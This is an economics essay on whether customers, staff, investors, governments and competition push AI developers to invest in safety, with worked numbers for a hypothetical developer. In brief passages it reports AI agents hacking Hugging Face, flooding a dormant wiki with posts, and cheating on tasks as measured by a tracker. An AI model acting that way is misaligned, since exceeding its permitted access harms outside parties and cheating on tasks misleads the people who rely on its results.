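The pattern makes sense if customers punish a company mainly to protect themselves. A builder who hears that a steel mill poisoned a river learns nothing about the quality of its steel. The people who live by the river were never the mill's customers, so they can't punish it by buying elsewhere.

This difference can decide whether our developer skimps. In the noisy case, skimping saves $400 million and raises the yearly chance of an incident from 5 to 30 percent. With those figures fixed, suppose the direct bill for an incident is $150 million. If the developer's total loss is 12 times that, or $1,800 million, skimping costs it an expected 0.9 × 0.25 × $1,800 million, or $405 million, which is just enough to deter it. With a multiple of four, the expected cost is only $135 million. If the victims are outsiders and the developer pays nothing beyond the bill,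 it is about $34 million. Legal penalties alone would deter the developer only if the bill came to about $1.8 billion.

The worst AI disasters that people worry about, such as an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer. Some smaller incidents have already affected outsiders. According to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, rogue AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's agents also filled a dormant German wiki for software developers with thousands of posts.

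But unlike pollution, an AI incident can give customers a selfish reason to react. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, businesses that use the same agent may worry about their own. Customers have much less reason to react if the danger comes from other users. A model that would help a terrorist make a weapon may work well for an insurer, and the extra testing that prevents such misuse might make the model refuse some of the insurer's harmless requests.

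### Customers: leaving and checking

Customers can take their business elsewhere, but in air travel they soon return. After a DC-10 crashed in Sioux City in 1989, about a third of passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the plane for the first two weeks. Eight weeks after the crash, bookings were within 10 percent of their old level. Rose also describes a study of 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985, in which the airlines involved lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, though the estimate is imprecise.

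Suppose all our developer's customers left after an incident but came back two months later. The developer would lose a sixth of a year's rent, or $50 million. Even if skimping made an incident certain, that loss would be much less than the $400 million the developer saved by skimping.

Polls show that people can distrust AI and keep using it. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, reports that more than three-quarters of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even as its use keeps growing. In a Gallup survey, nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good. People who distrust all AI companies equally have no reason to switch between them, so these polls can't show whether a careless developer would lose customers to a careful one.

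Business customers may be more selective. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has presented the company as the one most committed to safety, and Gioino writes that this has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. If those buyers pay more for that reassurance, the premium is the rent that the theory requires. But Gioino argues that talking about safety can backfire because it reminds people of danger. By the 1930s airlines had an unwritten rule against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights or maintenance work. A developer will find it harder to charge for its caution if advertising it scares people.

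Customers also have to notice that something is wrong, and checking costs money. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model this as a repeated game between users and developers, and define trust as checking less often. Each developer's AI is either safe or unsafe throughout the game. Users can always use it, never use it, or decide based on what they find when they check.

Let b be what a developer earns per round when someone uses its AI, k the extra cost of making it safe, and v the penalty that an institution such as a regulator imposes for unsafe AI. If users never check, a safe developer earns b − k per round and an unsafe one earns b − v. Safety then pays only if the penalty exceeds its cost. If users check every round and leave when they find the AI is unsafe, an unsafe developer earns b − v only once. Over r rounds, safety pays if

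b − k > (b − v)/r.

With the parameters from some of Bashir and colleagues' simulations (b = 4, k = 0.5, v = 0.1 and ten rounds), a safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 if nobody checks and 0.39 if everybody does, so checking makes up for a weak penalty.

Once every developer is safe, users who don't check do better than those who do, because checking has a cost and no longer brings any benefit. Other users copy them, and unsafe AI becomes profitable again. In the simulations with this weak penalty, developers stayed safe if the cost of checking was low. When a check cost an eighth of what a user gained from safe AI, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost a quarter, users stopped checking, developers stopped making safe AI, and users eventually stopped using AI.

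Bashir and colleagues also find a stable outcome in which everybody uses unsafe AI. This can happen when the penalty is lower than the cost of safety and unsafe AI is still better for the user than no AI. The model counts only harm to the user, so this outcome seems especially likely when the harm falls on someone else.

They recommend combining meaningful penalties with cheap checks. This assumes that a check shows whether the AI is safe, which is optimistic for testing that even experts can't judge from outside.

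In our example, the developer stays honest only if the customers who check on it bring in most of its income. A developer that skimps undetected earns $700 million a year, its usual $300 million plus the $400 million it saves. Suppose some customers check every year and leave for good if they find skimping, while the rest never find out. If the customers who check bring in a share m of the developer's income, skimping every year is worth $700 million + 9 × (1 − m) × $700 million in present value, while staying honest is worth $3,000 million. The developer therefore stays honest only if m is above about 63 percent. Each customer would rather leave the checking to others, so a group that large may be hard to sustain unless somebody checks on behalf of all of them.

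### Employees: the people who can see the work

A developer's staff can see much of what customers can't, including who runs the tests and what happens to the results. They can speak up, leave, or tell outsiders.

Employees leaving can be a serious threat to a company when skilled people are scarce, and it can also create a competitor. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and went on to help found Anthropic. But if the employees who care most about safety leave first, they punish the company for skimping on it and also make further skimping easier, because fewer people remain who would object.

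Telling outsiders is riskier for the employee. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement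 on safety.

Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. An employee might leak a company's legitimate secrets while sincerely believing it helps safety. A company could also use its secrecy rules as a pretext to silence a critic. Both accounts could be partly true if nobody had made clear how much a researcher may tell an outside evaluator.

OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy in January, nine months before the dismissals. The policy protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy. But if the remaining researchers believe Korbak's account, they will be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Some may do the same even if they believe OpenAI's account, because saying less is the safest way to obey a rule on sensitive information. Either way, outsiders would learn less about work they already struggle to see.

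### Investors: punishment at second hand

Investors can punish a developer by selling their shares or refusing to provide more money, but in the event studies they mostly react to what they expect others to do. In the pollution study, the loss in share value rose with the size of the eventual fine or damage award, but didn't depend on the type of harm or who brought the case. Shareholders who expect an AI incident to lead to neither lost customers nor fines have no financial reason to punish the developer.

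Nobody can run the same kind of study on most incidents at OpenAI, because they happened before the company had a public share price. In August 2026 it was still preparing to sell shares to the public. Google's parent company has been listed for years, but it has so many other sources of revenue that only a very large AI safety incident would stand out from ordinary movements in its share price.

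A stock market listing will make investors' reactions easier to measure, but it won't necessarily make the developer safer, because financial punishment can leave a company with less to spend on safety. Rose's research on 35 US airlines found that a five-percentage-point rise in operating margin, such as from 5 to 10 percent, was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents the next year and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The link may not hold for the largest airlines. Still, the finding suggests that investors who want safety would do better to threaten punishment than to carry it out.

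### Governments: a partner with its own aims

Governments can punish a company on behalf of people who have no dealings with it. When a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10 percent in four days. They fell by another 10 percent when the US aviation regulator grounded every DC-10. After another DC-10 crashed in Sioux City ten years later, the manufacturer's shares moved with the market, although early reports blamed the design of the plane's hydraulic system. Rose suggests that investors in 1979 may have been reacting to the regulator more than to any damage to the company's reputation.

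Governments also learn things that the public doesn't. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that signs up must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to the authorities, not the public. A regulator could therefore punish a developer for something its customers never hear about.

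A government that is also a customer may want something other than safety. In 2026 the US Defense Department penalized Anthropic for keeping restrictions on the use of its models. Gioino mentions that Amodei had raised concerns with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Under the theory, an effective enforcer needs to know what it wants, see when it isn't getting it, and have a lot of business to withdraw. The department met all three conditions.

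In the theory of relational contracts, the partner's wishes need not be good for anyone else. Suppose a military customer provides $60 million of our developer's $300 million annual rent and threatens to leave next year unless the developer drops a restriction. Refusing would cost the developer 9 × $60 million, or $540 million. The other customers' $240 million a year is worth $2,160 million. The developer will keep the restriction for commercial reasons only if dropping it would drive away customers who bring in at least a quarter of that. Those customers would have to know about the change and care enough to leave. The military customer might also use the model in secret, and the other customers might then never learn how the change affected that use.

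The Defense Department dispute shows that a developer will sometimes accept a penalty to keep a restriction. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic acted on principle or to protect its reputation with other customers and its staff, because a developer that cared only about profit might also have refused to drop the restriction if it expected them to notice.

### What the public signals measure

Better information would let all four groups punish a careless developer more accurately. Two new sources of information appeared in the second half of 2026, after a year in which outsiders sometimes found problems before developers disclosed them.

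OpenAI began reporting incidents after researchers exposed one. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German site where people had made only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026) reported that within two weeks OpenAI had pledged to disclose incidents within six to twelve days.

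Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16. Most dated from May or June, so the public heard about them months later. The new deadline should shorten that delay if OpenAI keeps to it. The pledge also covers a gap in the European code. The Next Web notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories, because it involved no clear security breach or serious harm.

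A count of published incidents is a poor guide to how much a developer invests in safety. Suppose a careful developer has ten incidents in a year and detects nine, while a careless one has 30 and detects six. If both publish every incident they detect, customers who compare the totals will punish the careful developer. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident has the same weakness, because a developer can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. The DSEwiki case is informative partly because outsiders found it, so learning about it didn't depend on how hard OpenAI was looking or how willing it was to publish.

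Independent tests avoid that problem. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. A customer can use these large differences to choose a model without knowing how the developer tested it.

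The tracker measures behavior, though, and Google's results show that this can be a poor guide to a company's overall effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A customer can't tell from the scores whether Google spent less on the safety of one model or whether similar work succeeded on one and failed on the other. OpenAI's low score and its 19 incidents also give conflicting evidence, although they concern different models and circumstances.

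A developer that knows customers are watching a score can also work to improve that score. Training a model not to cheat in situations like Gray Swan's helps customers whose tasks resemble them, but it is little evidence of whether the developer looked for rarer and more dangerous behavior. A tracker of common misbehavior therefore gives our developer almost no reason to keep spending the $300 million of its safety budget that guards only against catastrophe.

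Information about staff and budgets would measure investment more closely, but it can be just as hard to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups. The OECD's summary treats this as a loss of dedicated oversight. The same number of people might be doing the same work under different managers, or the work might now come second to a product deadline. The employees who do the work are best placed to know which is true.

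## How much do AI developers value the future?

Customers, staff, investors and governments can only threaten a developer with later losses, which works only if the developer cares about later years. So far, the developer in the example has valued a dollar next year at 90 cents today. That figure combines several factors, and some of them are very unusual in AI developers' case.

### What goes into the discount factor

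Investors could put their money elsewhere, so they expect a yearly return, k, on what they put into a company. This is the company's cost of capital. The company may also fail, with probability f each year, in which case its owners collect nothing more. Together these give

δ = (1 − f)/(1 + k).

A cost of capital of 6 percent and a 4.6 percent chance of failure give the δ of 0.9 used in the example. In the noisy case, where careful developers also have incidents and customers leave after any incident, the promise holds only if δ is at least 0.879. If the chance of failure rose to 7 percent, δ would fall to 0.877 and the developer would skimp on safety.

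A company can also stay in business after its reputation stops earning it anything. Its customers might come to care only about capability, for example, or it might leave that line of business. If this happens with probability h each year, the developer should use δ(1 − h) in place of δ. The promise then holds until h reaches about 36 percent if customers always find out about skimping within a year, but only until about 2.3 percent in the noisy case.

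Growth can have the opposite effect. Suppose the rent and the savings from skimping both grow by a fraction g each year, so the developer faces the same choice every year on a larger scale. Future rents then count as if the discount factor were δ(1 + g). With 5 percent growth, the future rent that skimping puts at risk in the noisy case rises from about $466 million to $693 million, and the promise holds until h reaches about 7 percent. If only the savings grew, they would exceed the $466 million in the fifth year, and customers who foresaw this would stop paying for the promise before then.

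If rents in the noisy case grew by more than about 17 percent a year forever, the formula would give them an infinite present value. Anyone who applies it to a young industry therefore has to guess when growth will slow.

### When money is short

A shortage of cash can make skimping more tempting even if the developer's prospects haven't changed. Suppose a dollar in hand this year is worth $1.20 to the developer, because it would otherwise have to borrow on very poor terms. The $400 million it could save by skimping is then worth $480 million, which is more than the $466 million at risk in the noisy case.

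The link between airline profits and accidents in the previous section fits this idea. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found it in records from 1957 to 1986.

The link between airlines' profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it less likely that the link exists just because some managers are good at both.

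The effect was strongest among smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents (hazardous events short of an accident). The largest airlines' accidents showed no clear link to profits. Rose suggests that these airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the aviation regulator may have constrained them more tightly. Frontier developers can also raise a lot of money, but no regulator inspects their safety work as closely as the US aviation regulator inspects an airline's.

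Financial trouble affects ordinary service too. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that service quality, measured by mishandled baggage and late flights, fell when airlines were in financial distress, even after allowing for the possibility that bad service had helped cause the distress. If airlines in trouble let service slip even though passengers notice a missing suitcase the same day, a developer in trouble has even less reason to protect safety work that its customers can't see.

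BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. On this evidence, the riskiest company may be one close to its profit goal, where a small saving could determine whether it meets that goal.

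### What AI developers stand to gain and owe

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an amended securities filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term deals, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

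According to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), about $448 billion of those commitments fall before the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic warned investors that its customers mostly pay for what they use, often without a long-term contract, whereas its own commitments generally last for years.

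OpenAI is losing money faster, even as its quarterly revenue has reached $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter and expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to press reports collected in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. In February, OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend $600 billion on computing. By July it planned to spend $856 billion, though it had lowered its forecast cash burn to $278 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

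These figures support two opposite conclusions about safety. One is that developers with such prospects have a great deal to lose. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at its November stock market listing. If only 1 percent of that depended on customers believing that Anthropic is careful, the company would have $15 billion to protect. Large financial commitments make losing customers more dangerous, because the company would still owe the money after the customers left.

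On the other view, the same spending commitments make it hard for developers to put off revenue. Delaying a launch loses revenue immediately, while skimping on safety only raises the chance of an incident later. A developer that has to pay for a data center next year may not be able to afford to be cautious, even if caution would be more profitable over ten years.

The second view seems to fit OpenAI better than Anthropic for now. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its listing raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. But these funds cover only part of its spending commitments, and its quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. If growth slows much further, Anthropic could face the same pressure.

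### A short future or a more valuable one

The people who run these companies expect AI to change the world, so their view of the future is unusual. Inquisitr reported that in a November 2026 investor video, Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke of an "age of miracles" if the company gets this right, and said it must manage the risks carefully. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's listing documents as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

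Suppose the head of our developer expects a change so thorough that today's customers and their opinions will stop mattering. If the change has the same chance h of happening each year, the average wait is 1/h years. The table shows the future rent that the developer puts at risk by skimping on safety. The developer will keep its promise only if that rent is at least $400 million.

| Average wait | Customers always find out within a year | Noisy case |
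|---|---|---|
| No change expected | $2,700 million | $466 million |
| 20 years | $1,769 million | $342 million |
| 10 years | $1,279 million | $264 million |
| 5 years | $771 million | $171 million |
| 2.5 years | $352 million | $83 million |

If customers reliably discover skimping, a leader who expects the world to change in five years would still keep the promise. If customers' information is noisy, even a leader who expects that change to take 40 years would skimp. Poor information therefore does much more damage when leaders expect the world to change soon.

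But the leader may think that a good reputation will be worth more after the change. Governments and large companies might give their most important work only to a developer they trust. Suppose the expected wait is five years and a developer still trusted at that point receives a single prize. In the noisy case, a prize of about $1.6 billion would be enough for the leader to keep its promise. That is less than six years of the current rent, and small compared with what these leaders seem to expect.

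The prize has this effect only if a developer must keep its customers' trust to win it. If the prize goes to whoever builds the most capable system first, the developer gains nothing from a clean record and may have good reason to hurry, as a later section explains. Two leaders with the same forecast could therefore treat safety in opposite ways, depending on whether they think trust or speed will decide who wins.

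### Customers can't see how patient a developer is

A customer doesn't know what a developer's leaders privately expect. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied a similar problem between a firm and a worker. The firm promises a bonus for good results, which both sides can see but no court can verify. Only the firm knows whether it is committed, meaning it would earn little if the relationship ended, or uncommitted, meaning it has a good outside option.

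Halac found that a firm can never fully reveal its commitment through the contract it chooses. A committed firm cannot prove itself by offering a large bonus, because the offer appeals even more to an uncommitted firm, which can collect the extra effort and then refuse to pay.

When the firm makes the offers, both the committed and uncommitted types may promise only what the uncommitted firm would pay, so workers make less effort than a committed firm could have inspired. Or both may promise large bonuses until the uncommitted firm breaks its word. Workers accept this risk only if they already think the firm is probably committed, and they have to be paid for taking it. Their effort may grow over the years as their confidence grows, until the firm cheats.

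Halac gives the example of Eastman Kodak, whose workers worried about constant restructuring and a possible takeover. The company responded with a formal plan that guaranteed severance pay and other benefits. A developer could similarly turn part of its safety promise into a formal contract, but only the part that a court can check.

Customers' doubts about a developer's patience can also weaken a patient developer's incentive to keep its safety promise. Suppose customers in the noisy case pay the full $300 million premium only if they are certain that the developer is patient, and otherwise pay in proportion to their confidence. If they stay 80 percent sure, they pay $240 million, and the patient developer would risk only about $372 million by skimping, less than the $400 million it could save. It keeps its promise only if customers are at least 86 percent sure that it is patient. The promise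 alone shouldn't make them that sure, since an impatient developer can make the same one.

### Who gets to be patient

Some developers have tried to protect long-term aims through their governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

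Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders can't respond to a bad quarter by replacing the founders' chosen directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no end date.

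The founders' voting control protects the company from impatient shareholders, but it also makes the founders' view of the future more important. If they decided that only the next three years mattered, shareholders with a longer view couldn't outvote them. The trustees might object, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks designed for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank.

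Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The pledge reduces a founder's part of the savings from skimping and of the future rent equally, so it doesn't make skimping less profitable relative to its risks, but it does leave more room for other motives. The trustees receive neither the savings nor the rent, so if they defend a safety promise, it is because they believe in it.

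OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the directors of the for-profit company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The foundation could in principle accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But neither a foundation nor a trust can supply tens of billions of dollars a year, and investors who can't vote can still refuse to put in more money. Control of the board by a foundation or trust therefore leads a developer to value the future more mainly while the developer has enough cash.

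A public listing can help with that by raising money and lowering the risk of failure. The share price also reflects distant profits, so a shareholder who plans to sell next year still wants buyers to expect profits in ten years. But buyers can't price safety work they can't see. If our developer skimps on safety and its owners sell before customers find out, the owners keep the savings and collect the $2,700 million that buyers pay for future rents that will never arrive.

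Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Someone who sells only that much still has most of their wealth at risk, so the first-day sales probably had little effect on how much staff valued the company's future. The effect would grow as they sold more. A listed company also has to report its results every quarter, which gives its managers regular targets to meet.

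## What does competitive entry do to the reward for being trusted?

Even a patient developer with plenty of cash can lose its reason to be careful if rivals compete away the extra profit it earns from its reputation. In the noisy case, the developer breaks its promise once that extra profit falls from $300 million a year to about $258 million, a drop of 14 percent. If customers always found out about skimping within a year, the extra profit could fall by 85 percent, to about $44 million, before the developer broke its promise.

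But new competitors also give customers an alternative. The noisy case assumes that every customer leaves after an incident, which is unlikely if nobody else sells anything as good. If half of them would stay and the rent is still $300 million, skimping puts only about $276 million at risk, and the developer skimps. If a good rival then enters and every customer would leave, the amount at risk rises to $466 million and the developer keeps its promise. If more rivals push the rent down to $250 million, the amount at risk falls to $388 million and the developer skimps again.

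### Why a discount can undermine quality

Klein and Leffler assumed that customers would distrust a firm that charged less than the others, because it would have too little to lose. But Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, pointed out that a firm is careful this year because of the profits it expects in later years, and a one-year discount doesn't reduce those. Customers who understand this should accept the discount.

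Suppose our developer gives up its whole $300 million rent for a year to win customers from its rivals. If this raises its rent by $34 million a year from then on, the discount pays for itself, because the increase is worth 9 × $34 million, or $306 million. The developer would also have more to lose than before, so customers could believe its promise. But its rivals have the same incentive to offer discounts. If they all keep doing so, they never earn the future rents that were supposed to keep them careful. In Kranton's model, there is then no stable outcome in which firms always produce high quality.

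This happens only if enough of the new customers stay. If they leave for another discount a year later, the first discount isn't profitable, and the firm has good reason to cheat them while it can. Price competition is therefore most dangerous when customers will switch firms for a discount and then stay.

Firms can avoid the problem by agreeing not to undercut each other. Medieval European guilds set quality standards. German butchers' guilds, for example, banned members from putting worm-eaten meat in sausages. Guilds also restricted working hours and the number of apprentices. Kranton argues that these limits on competition may have helped maintain quality, though they also benefited members. When the American medical profession restricted entry in the early twentieth century, physicians' real incomes more than doubled.

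The few modern studies that Kranton reviews have mixed results. Advertising lowered the price and quality of optometrists' services in the United States, and quality fell when Britain introduced competitive bidding for some health services. In routine legal work in Britain, however, competition lowered prices and made customers more satisfied.

AI developers would struggle to restrict competition as the guilds did. A society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe construction, but the Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. The same defense would probably fail for developers that agreed to keep prices high to pay for safety.

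### How rivals can keep a trusted firm careful

When customers see only noisy signals, a firm with an excellent reputation is tempted to take less care, because customers will blame an incident on bad luck. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, showed that competition can remove this temptation. After an incident, customers may still be 94 percent sure that a developer is careful, but they will leave if they are 99 percent sure of a rival that charges the same. Competition therefore also explains why customers would leave a developer they still think well of, which was only assumed in the noisy-signal case.

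Firms that avoid failures also pick up the customers of firms that don't, which makes a clean record more valuable. In Hörner's basic model, the premium that successful firms eventually earn is, in the notation of the noisy case,

premium = c × [(1 − δ)/δ] ÷ [(p − q)/(1 − q)].

With our numbers, this comes to about $169 million a year, compared with the $258 million the developer needs if it never gains customers from its rivals. The formula assumes that the cost of care grows in proportion to the number of customers. However, as in the noisy case, some careful developers lose all their customers through bad luck.

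Hörner and Kranton disagree about how customers should interpret a discount. In Hörner's model, prices are already as low as they can be without making firms careless, so customers take any further cut as a sign of cheating, and this belief protects the premium. Buyers of AI models are less likely to hold it, because a lower price may just mean the developer has found a cheaper way to run its model.

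Hörner's basic result also fails if switching is costly. Suppose an incident would cost our insurer $10 million. Moving from a developer it is 94 percent sure of to one it is 99 percent sure of would lower its yearly chance of an incident by about 1.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $1.2 million in present value, so the insurer stays if adapting its software would cost $2 million.

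### Too few rivals or too many

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, put both effects into one condition. A firm keeps its promise if

gain from cheating ≤ present value of a good reputation − present value of a bad one.

Competition can reduce all three amounts. With few rivals, a firm that loses its good name still earns almost as much as before, because customers have little choice. With very many rivals, even a trusted firm earns almost nothing. In one of Bar-Isaac's examples, the firm can keep its promise if it has between 3 and 23 rivals, but not if it has fewer or more. The table applies Bar-Isaac's formulas to that example and shows both amounts as a percentage of a trusted firm's yearly profit.

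| Number of rivals | Gain from cheating | Present value of the loss | Promise holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 4.9% | No |
| 10 | 14.8% | 15.5% | Yes |
| 30 | 37.7% | 36.9% | No |

The example assumes thin margins and a very impatient firm, so its numbers can't be used to estimate the ideal number of AI developers. They do show why Kranton found only harm from competition. In Kranton's model, a firm caught cheating earns nothing afterwards, however few rivals it has, so extra rivals can't make the punishment any worse. That assumption seems too strict for AI, because a careless developer with the best AI model would probably keep many of its customers until somebody else offered one nearly as good.

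### What an extra coffee mill did in Rwanda

The best evidence on entry comes from Rwanda's coffee industry, which already had several competitors. For *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020) surveyed the country's coffee mills and the farmers around them in 2012. Mills and farmers rely on promises that no court enforces. A farmer who borrows from a mill before the harvest may then sell the crop to someone else, and a mill that receives coffee cherries for partial payment may never pay the rest. In a later survey, a third of the farmers who reported such delayed payments said that a mill had defaulted on one.

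Comparing mills in crowded areas with mills in quiet ones could mislead, because new mills may choose to open near badly run ones. The researchers therefore scored every square kilometer of the country using criteria that engineers had drawn up in the early 2000s for good mill sites, such as access to water and roads. They then compared mills whose surroundings within 5 kilometers were equally suitable, but where the land 5 to 10 kilometers away differed in suitability. Mills with more suitable land in that outer ring had more competitors.

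This isolates the effect of competition as long as the outer ring affects a mill only through competition. Farmers there might, for example, have better jobs available and so need a mill's loans less. The researchers checked for this and found no link between the suitability of the land and farmers' access to other markets, jobs or financial services.

An additional mill within 10 kilometers reduced the use of unwritten arrangements by 0.28 standard deviations. Loans before the harvest, delayed payments and help after the harvest all declined by similar amounts. The mills processed less coffee, received it less regularly and had higher unit costs. Farmers got no better price for their cherries and sold fewer of them to mills overall. They processed more at home instead, which earned them about 140 Rwandan francs per kilogram rather than 200. Their coffee revenue fell by about 8 percent.

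Some of this happened because farmers had more places to sell and were more tempted to break their promises. But a farmer's arrangement with a mill also weakened when the mill faced competition from mills that farmer couldn't sell to, probably because the mill was making less profit and so had less to lose. An AI developer whose rent shrinks also has less to lose.

The average mill already had six competitors, so the study shows the effect of adding one more to a crowded market. It can't show whether a monopoly would have kept its promises better. VoxDev's *The dangers of emerging-market competition* suggests that its warning applies to other emerging markets and global supply chains that depend on such promises. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a new frontier developer might still do more good than harm.

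### Competition among a developer's customers

Many of a developer's customers compete with each other, which affects how much they will pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates fees. Each firm can add its own safety training before it competes for customers, and the firms bear the cost of any accidents.

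A firm that reduces its accident costs can take business from its rivals, so competing firms invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. With five firms whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a given reduction in accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that achieves it as to the industry. But competition also lowers profits, so each firm invests less as the number of firms grows.

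The provider's work makes every firm's product safer, so the provider has more reason to invest when it has more customers. It may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose our developer's $400 million of testing saves its customers $900 million in accidents. If it can recover only 40 percent of that by charging more, it gets $360 million and loses $40 million on the testing.

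Tsoy also considers rival providers and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Either gives firms a better alternative, and in the model this lowers the provider's fees without changing how much it invests. But firms in the model know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee, so it can't skimp without their knowing. If firms couldn't see the investment, lower fees would leave the provider with less rent to lose, and so less reason to keep its promise to invest.

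In the main version of the model, the provider also suffers no direct reputational loss when an accident happens. This version covers errors that become less common with more training data, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### The race to the top

Some people in the industry think competition can make all developers safer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top." In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described it as trying to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example." If customers and talented staff prefer a careful company, its rivals have to become more careful to keep up. Amodei's example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which Anthropic took up early and other companies later adopted.

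Developers have copied each other's published policies too. In September 2023, Anthropic released a safety framework, a policy on which risks a developer will test for and what it will do about them. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so rivalry may explain only part of the copying.

One objection is that copying removes the advantage that made safety profitable. Amodei accepted that Anthropic loses some of its edge when others catch up, and said it then has to find something new to do. Copying needn't destroy the incentive completely, because a developer that fell behind could still lose customers. But Kranton's problem returns if several equally trusted developers compete on price.

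Rivals also have more reason to copy what customers can see, such as a published policy, than to spend months searching for flaws, which customers can't see. A company has to stay close to the frontier for its example to influence others, and this adds to the pressure on everyone else to release models quickly.

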